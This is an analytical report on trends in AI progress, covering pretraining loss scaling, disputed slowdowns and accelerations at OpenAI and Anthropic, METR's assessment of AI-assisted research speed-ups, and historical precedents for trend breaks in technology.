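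Finally, a given fall in loss may bring less useful ability than it used to. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) describes one way to convert loss into ability, based on how long a model could fool a perfect judge who tries to tell its writing from a person's. Each token adds, on average, roughly the reducible loss, $L - E$, to the judge's evidence, so the length of text over which the model can pass for human is proportional to $1/(L - E)$. Removing 11% of the reducible loss makes that length only 12% longer. Using this method, Liu estimated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of world GDP. But a model can be very useful without passing for human, and the estimate leaves out everything developers do after pretraining.

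### The dispute of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

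Sutskever gave a reason in a talk at the NeurIPS conference that December. Computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, so "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". His argument is that developers will run out of text and the loss will then fall less than the scaling law predicts.

The laboratories mostly disagreed that returns had slowed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought that scaling would probably continue and that model-generated text could help with the shortage of data. Google's Sundar Pichai expected further progress but said it would get harder because the easy gains were gone. None of them published a loss curve, so outsiders could not tell which kind of slowdown, if any, had occurred.

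Meta's Llama 3.1 models, from July 2024, offered a small public test of returns to compute because Meta trained all three sizes on about 15 trillion tokens. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took almost nine times the compute and added 10 points to the ECI score in Epoch AI's data. Going from 70 to 405 billion took almost six times the compute and added 3.5 points. That is about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute for the first step and about 5 for the second. Returns may therefore have been smaller for larger models, but the scores are uncertain by several points, which is enough to produce such a difference by chance.

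Developers can partly address Sutskever's concern about data by finding better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of the public data sets and training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, better data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and better models and methods had the same effect as using 3.7 times. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to about 44 times the compute, or growth of 1.9 times a year.

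These gains may be smaller at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. They also warn that developers can only filter a fixed internet so far, and that the main source of pretraining progress would stall if model-generated text turned out to be a poor substitute. They have no particular reason to expect this, but they did not test such text.

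### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 but has never published its training compute. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, estimated that it used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. If that is right, compute grew about 3.2-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, compared with about 5.3-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Slower growth in compute would therefore explain part of the slowdown.

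The table compares GPT-4.5 with three other OpenAI models. The losses and AECI scores come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | ECI | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 128.8 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.7 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137.6 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 147.1 | 149 |

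GPT-4.5 scored almost 9 ECI points above GPT-4o, a gain equivalent to nearly two doublings of the time horizon. Some of that gain may come from nine months of improvements to the later stages of training, but larger-scale pretraining evidently still helped. But o1, released about ten weeks before GPT-4.5, had scored 5 points above it with a loss no better than GPT-4o's. The matching losses also support analysts' belief that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model.

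Whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the scaling law depends on $E$, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 and GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o. If $E$ is 0.6 on OpenAI's test text, the loss should have fallen by 0.033, close to the actual drop of 0.028. If $E$ is 0.4, it should have fallen by 0.055, about twice the actual drop.

GPT-4.5's cost was a clearer problem. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for its input as for GPT-4o's, and 15 times as much for its output. About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which cost less than GPT-4o and has nearly the same ECI score as GPT-4.5. It announced the same day that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. The 2024 reports were right that the model would be disappointing for its size, but the returns to pretraining had not disappeared.

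### Faster progress with a flat loss

GPT-4.5 was an exception. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, which is almost three years older. The ECI rose by 27 points between those two models.

This is possible because researchers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so the loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns afterwards. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140. Todd notes the irony, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the faster ECI trend began while people were saying that pretraining was hitting a wall.

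The new methods may even have partly caused the slowdown in pretraining. When reinforcement learning offered larger gains for the money, it made sense for companies to put more compute and staff into it and let pretraining grow more slowly. A company's pretraining loss could therefore stay flat while it improved its models as fast as it could.

### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured every loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their losses and use them to inform shared safety standards.

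In METR's analysis two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the figures and found a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before the breakpoint and 0.156 per year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, the loss falls as much in five months as it did in the previous three years. The ratio ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

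Part of the early drop in loss only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has a loss similar to that of GPT-4.5, from 14 months earlier. A chart of OpenAI's best loss to date would therefore show little or no progress between those two models and a steep drop only after April 2026.

The shape of the chart may also be a measurement artefact, as Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz is also concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each new token covers 5% more text, the loss per token rises by about 5%, even though the model is no worse at predicting. This increase of 0.043 equals almost two years of progress at the old rate.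 Such an error would make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were and exaggerate the slope ratio, but it would not explain why the loss then fell so fast.

METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index, the MCI. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its ECI score was about 9 points higher. If that relation still held, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add about 49 points a year to the ECI from pretraining alone. OpenAI's actual gain from GPT-5.3 Codex in February to GPT-6 Astra in September was about 10 points, or 17 a year.

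On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this, which Techkoll summarises. Models may differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use extra output tokens. The ECI and the MCI let models write at length, so better use of long answers could have raised scores on both while the loss was flat. If OpenAI's gains then shifted from the use of long answers towards prediction, the loss would show a break but the capability measures would not. Scoring the same models with strict limits on answer length could test this, because the break should appear in those scores if the hypothesis is right.

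### A backlog or a lasting change

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a simpler cause for the break in the loss. For about two years OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it had a new model, code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research that had piled up and then scaled up quickly with computing power it had not yet used for pretraining. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which fits the gap of five or six months that gw infers between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

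Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12. Whether two years of accumulated research and computing power are enough to produce that drop depends on the scaling law. The table shows how much more effective compute it would take to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.78. Effective compute counts better data and methods as if they were extra computation.

| Irreducible loss | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.15$ |
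|---|---|---|
| $E = 0$ | 17 times | 2.6 times |
| $E = 0.4$ | 240 times | 6 times |
| $E = 0.6$ | 27,000 times | 30 times |

Suppose OpenAI would normally have increased its pretraining compute fourfold a year and gained another 1.9-fold from better data and methods, the rate that Patel and Han found. Two missed years would then leave a backlog of about 57-fold. That is enough to explain the whole fall in four of the six cases, so the backlog could plausibly account for it. The backlog is much too small if $\alpha$ is low and $E$ is 0.4 or more, but almost any explanation would be inadequate in those cases.

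Anthropic has also published a loss curve, running from Claude 1 to recent models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which may owe part of its strength to better pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

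That favours gw's account, since the larger break occurred at the company that had stalled. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain any speed-up at Anthropic. That would need a cause both companies shared, such as larger data centres or AI that helps with research. The timing doesn't fit exactly either, because Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's pretraining improving from GPT-5.3, which came out in early February, about a month before Spud.

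The two accounts differ most in their predictions for OpenAI's next base models. If OpenAI is working through a backlog, the loss may keep falling quickly for another model or two, until the company has used up its spare computing power and old research. The fall should then slow, though perhaps not to 0.022 a year, because that rate comes from a period when pretraining was going badly. Developers that never stalled should show only a small break. Clearing the backlog would be a level shift spread over a year or so.

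If pretraining research itself has sped up, the loss should keep falling fast after the backlog is gone, and other developers' curves should steepen too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. Even then, the loss can't fall in a straight line for long. At 0.156 a year it would go from 0.78 to zero in five years, but it must level off before it reaches $E$. So a flatter curve in 2028 would not prove that research had slowed.

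If the chart's shape is an artefact, the loss of OpenAI's models on a larger and more varied sample of text should show a much smaller break, or none. OpenAI could check this with models it already has. Testing the other two accounts will take longer. OpenAI has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2's, so loss is still falling, but both accounts allow for that. With a new base model every five or six months, two more would take until about the end of 2027.

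## The faster slope at Anthropic since late 2025

Anthropic tracks its own progress with AECI, a version of the ECI that adds internal benchmarks to public ones. AECI scores have risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half. The first sign of the change was a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was weak evidence on its own.

### One model above the line

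Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It scored well above the trend line for earlier Claude models, and METR later estimated that an early version had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Anthropic fitted a line with one bend to its AECI scores. The slope after the bend was 1.86 times the earlier slope with one choice of breakpoint and 4.28 times with another. The company credited the gain to human research rather than help from AI.

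The breakpoint matters this much because one high score raises the slope of the whole last segment, and raises it more when the segment is shorter. Suppose scores have been climbing by 15 points a year and the newest model lands 7 points above the line. If the new segment starts six months before that model, it has to gain the extra 7 points in half a year, which adds 14 points a year to the slope and makes the slope ratio 1.9. If it starts two months before, the same scores add 42 points a year and the ratio is 3.8.

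Claude Opus 4.7 came out soon afterwards and scored close to the old trend line, so including it would have lowered the new segment. But an analyst who keeps only record-setting models would have dropped it, because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. Fitting a trend only to record-setting models therefore biases the result towards showing breaks, because an unusually high score stays in the data while the ordinary scores that follow it are left out.

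### METR's assessment

Much better evidence arrived in November. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models. METR takes no payment for such work, though Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that AI companies give it access and free tokens.

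In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The later rate was roughly 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The result also depends on how analysts assume task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This is the measuring-scale problem again, and at the low end of that range the break nearly disappears.

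Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, so that part of the later rise was only the scores catching up to what the models could already do. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores distort the comparison and 1.9 is more accurate.

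Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, a figure METR called tentative.

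Readers cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. The public evidence for a break at Anthropic is therefore moderately good, but readers must rely mostly on METR's judgment about its cause.

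### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

The size of the ratio matters for Anthropic's safety policy as well as for forecasts. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July has a threshold for that case. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out its two conditions. Progress must be running, or about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

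In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was slightly below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

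By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thought the public findings showed that Anthropic had already met it.

That reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared the recent pace with a 19-month average that included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace, so the ratio that counts could be lower than 1.9. It could also be higher, because if AI was already helping in 2025, the baseline includes some of the effect it is meant to exclude. The policy's second condition is another difficulty, because if AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has made progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

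### How AI assistance could bend the trend

AI can steepen the trend by helping researchers find better training methods sooner. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. Anthropic reports that the amount of code its typical engineer merged was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose more steeply in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

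Even a true eightfold gain would not make models improve eight times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and some progress comes from larger training runs that need few new ideas. A simple way to express this is

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto L^{a}$$

where $L$ is the output of the researchers and $a$, the elasticity, measures how much of a gain in output carries through to progress. If $a$ were 1, doubling output would double the pace. The table shows the pace relative to no AI help at two lower values.

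| Gain in researcher output | Pace at $a = 0.4$ | Pace at $a = 0.19$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5.7 times | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 12 times | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 38 times | 4.3 | 2.0 |

The two columns roughly match the two sides of a disagreement from the spring about how much progress would speed up if Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic thought the effect would be much smaller, about what an elasticity of 0.19 gives.

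*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the model behind Greenblatt's figure. In this model, software progress (better algorithms and methods) is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Quadrupling labour therefore multiplies the pace of software progress by $4^{0.55}$, or about 2.1. If software accounts for two thirds of overall progress and the rest continues at its old rate, the overall pace is $1/3 + 2/3 \times 2.1$, or about 1.76 times the old one. To get 1.3 from the same fourfold gain, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.27. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how often researchers are held up by a shortage of compute for experiments rather than of ideas and working code.

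Anthropic and Greenblatt expected similar progress for opposite reasons. Anthropic combined a large gain in output with a low elasticity. Greenblatt used a higher elasticity but evidently expected a smaller gain. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate is above both.

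It does not show which elasticity is right, because nobody has a good measure of researcher output. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. If that is accurate and AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times its earlier level, the elasticity is about 0.2, close to Anthropic's value. If they are really four times as fast, it is about 0.4. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and had already warned in its May review that such surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers.

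Cotra starts from equal weights for labour and experiment compute, and calculates that doubling overall progress takes a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Cotra estimates that after several months of fast progress, keeping up the doubled pace may take a roughly tenfold gain.

The kind of trend break that AI assistance produces depends on whether the assistance keeps growing. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and then stops improving, progress speeds up at first but gradually falls back towards its old rate as ideas get harder to find, so the long-run effect is a level shift. The slope stays steeper only if the productivity gain keeps growing, and if it grows quickly enough, the trend curves upward. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the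 next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Tadepalli accepts that AI has helped but disputes how much. When each researcher can set up more experiments, a company has good reason to buy more compute to run them. If Anthropic raised its research compute in proportion to the gain from AI, compute would account for 45% of the extra software progress under the exponents in Greenblatt's model. Applying that split to METR's 80% would leave AI with about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. Figures for Anthropic's experiment compute could test this directly. However, the split between AI and compute is partly an accounting choice, since without AI the company would have had fewer experiments worth running on the extra compute.

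### A speed-up that OpenAI had first

The main alternative to METR's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning gave Anthropic the same boost it had given OpenAI about a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in November 2026 that each company had sped up only once. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's slope did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025.

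Scores for individual models fit the first part of this. OpenAI gained 22 points on AECI in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, or 24 a year, including the one-off jump to reasoning models. Anthropic gained 10 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 15 a year.

The frontier can hide such differences because it tracks only the leading developer. Suppose one company's best model scores 130 and improves by 10 points a year, while another's scores 120 and improves by 20. The frontier rises by 10 points in the first year, then by 20 points a year once the second company takes the lead, although neither company has changed pace. Todd found a similar effect in revenue. Annual growth in the leading AI companies' combined revenue rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026, largely because Anthropic, which was growing about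 tenfold a year, made up a growing share of the total.

According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI pulled ahead after its speed-up in 2024, and for a while its trend was almost the same as the frontier's. Anthropic's slope had been a little steeper than OpenAI's before either company's break. It became steeper again after it doubled, so Anthropic caught up and took over the frontier. OpenAI's earlier speed-up would also explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when all developers' models are included, since it had already raised the rate during the baseline period.

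nostalgebraist's strongest point is that nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 break, because agents were not yet good enough. A second doubling of about the same size, with roughly straight lines on either side, does not obviously need a new cause. OpenAI's recent record also counts against AI assistance as a general explanation. Its researchers rely heavily on coding agents too, yet METR found no break in the ECI to match the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which gw attributes to a backlog of human research.

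The timing is also awkward for METR's account, in which other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025 and AI was the main cause a year later. If the slope was constant throughout, AI's contribution must have grown at about the rate the others faded, which would be something of a coincidence. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests that the ratio may instead have been about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. Successive published estimates did rise, from at least 1.5 in the report Anthropic issued with Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later one and then METR's 1.9. But the estimates would also have risen as more data came in if the slope had been steep all along and the early fits had missed it.

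One objection to nostalgebraist's argument is that Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, but its slope did not rise until eight months later. Nostalgebraist could reply that Anthropic needed that time to scale up the training. METR also saw Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration. The public cannot see those figures, so METR's judgment deserves some weight but cannot settle the argument. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the cause. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment named hiring as a major cause, and another favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

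Both explanations could be partly right. Reinforcement learning could have started the speed-up in late 2025, and AI assistance could have kept it going after the easiest gains ran out. This combination fits METR's division between the two periods better than either cause alone.

### Model size and the choice of benchmarks

Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so a trend line from Opus to Mythos combines progress over time with the effect of greater size. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models don't fit that explanation, because they kept improving at the faster rate after the jump.

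A jump at Mythos followed by a faster slope fits METR's data well. dprkay redrew METR's chart this way and found that the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster slope starts ten weeks after the jump to allow for the time researchers take to make use of a new model. Model size may therefore account for roughly a third of the increase in slope that METR measured.

When dprkay left out Mythos models, recent progress looked even faster, at almost 35 points a year. That rate cannot last while the larger Mythos models gain 27 to 29 points a year, because the smaller models would soon overtake them. Smaller models may be catching up by training on Mythos outputs, which would be another temporary boost. dprkay thinks this is only part of the explanation, because Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos line.

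The choice of benchmarks is harder to rule out. Anthropic picks the internal tests in AECI and may train its models on similar tasks. nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's break also appears in the ordinary ECI, so the internal tests alone did not create it. But the two indexes share the same basic design and lean towards tasks with clear answers, so a change in training that favoured such tasks would raise both. dprkay raises the possibility that benchmark makers respond to each generation of models in a way that tends to produce straight lines, and that the whole pattern is noise that happens to match what people expected.

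### Data that could separate the explanations

The newest scores fit a lasting change of slope better than a one-off jump. Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that in early December Anthropic disclosed an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. The gap is about three months of progress at the faster rate, and a commenter in the same thread judged the new model to be on trend. However, the scale may have shifted slightly. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had given Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, a score of 177.1. The 2.3-point difference equals almost a month of progress.

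Data on Anthropic's inputs would help explain the faster slope. More scores will not identify the cause, because AI assistance and reinforcement learning can both produce a steep line. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute, and it includes a first snapshot of the company's own figures. A regular series could test Tadepalli's argument by showing whether experiment compute grew faster once AI was doing more of the work. If the series also reported reinforcement learning separately, outsiders could see whether a large expansion of that training came just before the break, as nostalgebraist's explanation requires.

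If AI assistance caused Anthropic's faster slope, OpenAI's and Google's slopes should rise again as their agents approach the ability of Anthropic's, even though both companies already have mature reasoning models. If Anthropic was only catching up, OpenAI should show no such second break, and Anthropic's slope should flatten as its returns to reinforcement learning diminish.

Analysts could isolate the effect of size by comparing models of similar training cost within one family. They could also test old and new Claude models on tasks written after all the models were finished, to see how much of the break comes from training aimed at familiar benchmarks. If such training is the main cause, the gains should be much smaller on the new tasks.

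If AI helps build better AI, which then helps more, the slope will rise again. This is the most distinctive prediction among the possible explanations. If AECI growth increased by half, from 29 to about 43 points a year, new models would move away from the present line by a little over a point a month. If each score has a standard error of two or three points, the gap would reach two standard errors in four or five months.

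## Whether trend breaks can be anticipated

A forecaster who knows only that trends sometimes break should allow a wider range of dates. If the next break will probably be upward, the central estimate should also move earlier. To draw a better trend line, the forecaster has to know roughly when the slope will change and by how much. Older technologies give a rough idea of how often breaks happen. Forecasts based on inputs such as computing power can sometimes indicate the direction of a break, but several people who published predictions about AI's growth rate with specific dates got even the direction wrong.

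### Jumps in older technologies

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so it counts as a 95-year jump.

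Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons, caused jumps of over a century that clearly stood out from the earlier trend. These numbers are upper limits for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend.

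Besides counting jumps, Grace (2020) made a quick count of slope changes in *Discontinuous progress in history* and found at least one sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, a slope change coincided with a jump. Grace thought a jump might therefore be a sign of further fast progress, but warned that the count needed checking. The table gives four examples from AI Impacts.

| Trend | Pace before | Pace after | Slope ratio |
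|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record, around the first jet-powered cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |
| Highest temperature of a superconductor, from 1987 | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 14 |
| Airspeed record, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Books produced in Western Europe, after the printing press | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years | 2.4 |

The link between jumps and slope changes is weaker than the figure of 14 out of 15 suggests. AI Impacts measured jumps against the old pace, so a large enough slope change automatically counts as a jump. If progress becomes twelve times as fast and the next record comes a year later, that record is 11 years ahead of the old trend. Most jumps also came without a slope change. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of ten years or more, and if each of the 14 trends had one slope change that came with a jump, only about one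 jump in six came with a slope change.

This study would not have counted the recent AI breaks. When reasoning models appeared, they were about 5 ECI points above the line for other models. That jump equals seven months of progress at the old pace of 8.3 points a year, far below the ten-year threshold. The slope ratio of 1.85 that Epoch AI found for 2024 is also smaller than any in the table.

These cases do not show which way the next break will go either. AI Impacts was looking for sudden progress, so it mostly found upward changes. Some of the trends stalled afterwards. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly 4,000 years. The *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, and apparently nobody built a larger one for some forty years.

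Grace points out that Royal Navy ships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. But the curve also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s. Forecasters who fit such curves to the time horizon face the same risk, because a curve can explain a surprising record and still be useless a decade later.

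AI's own history is more relevant but much too short to show how often trends break. The time horizon series has one clear slope change in about seven years. If such changes come at random, the 95% interval for the chance of another within two years runs from about 1% to 80%.

A jump is more predictable when it comes from one technology overtaking another that is improving more slowly. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, many times the speed of 1950s aircraft, and rocket speeds were also rising faster than aircraft speeds. Grace argues that anyone watching both trends could have forecast a large jump in the speed of intercontinental weapons once rockets had the range. Forecasters can use this method to estimate a jump's date and size, but only if they can see the faster trend before it overtakes the slower one.

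Outsiders may have been able to anticipate Anthropic's rise to the frontier, because they could compare its published models with its rivals'. They could not have anticipated reasoning models in the same way, because OpenAI published no results from them until September 2024. High-temperature superconductors were a similar surprise. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. Then, in the 1980s, researchers tried a new class of ceramic materials and reached about 125 K within a few years.

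### Forecasting from compute

Forecasters can also look at what drives a trend. If progress depends on computing power, and developers plan to slow their purchases of it, the trend should flatten when they do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies this reasoning to METR's time horizon.

In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by $A$, the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments:

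$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $E$ is the compute for experiments, $\lambda$ measures the returns to it, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If $E$ grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. When training and experiment compute grow together, this gives

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

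where each $g$ is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale and $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more training compute, which they put at about 0.45. The horizon therefore grows in proportion to compute. If compute growth halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. Adding the number of human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

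This works only if $\gamma$ stays constant as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues tested that on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in training compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute ($R^2 = 0.91$), but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. When they adjusted for models that had not used their compute efficiently, $R^2$ rose to 0.95. They considered the evidence limited.

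Under OpenAI's spending plans, as The Information reported them in September 2025, compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and then slows. With those plans as input, the model predicts the first one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% success, and seven years later than the simple trend at 80%. If the levelling-off in the open models is real, the delays would be even longer.

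Actual progress has been much faster than this. If horizons had doubled every seven months from one hour in early 2025, the first model with a 40-hour horizon would have arrived around March 2028, even without a compute slowdown. METR reported horizons of about 40 hours in November 2026.

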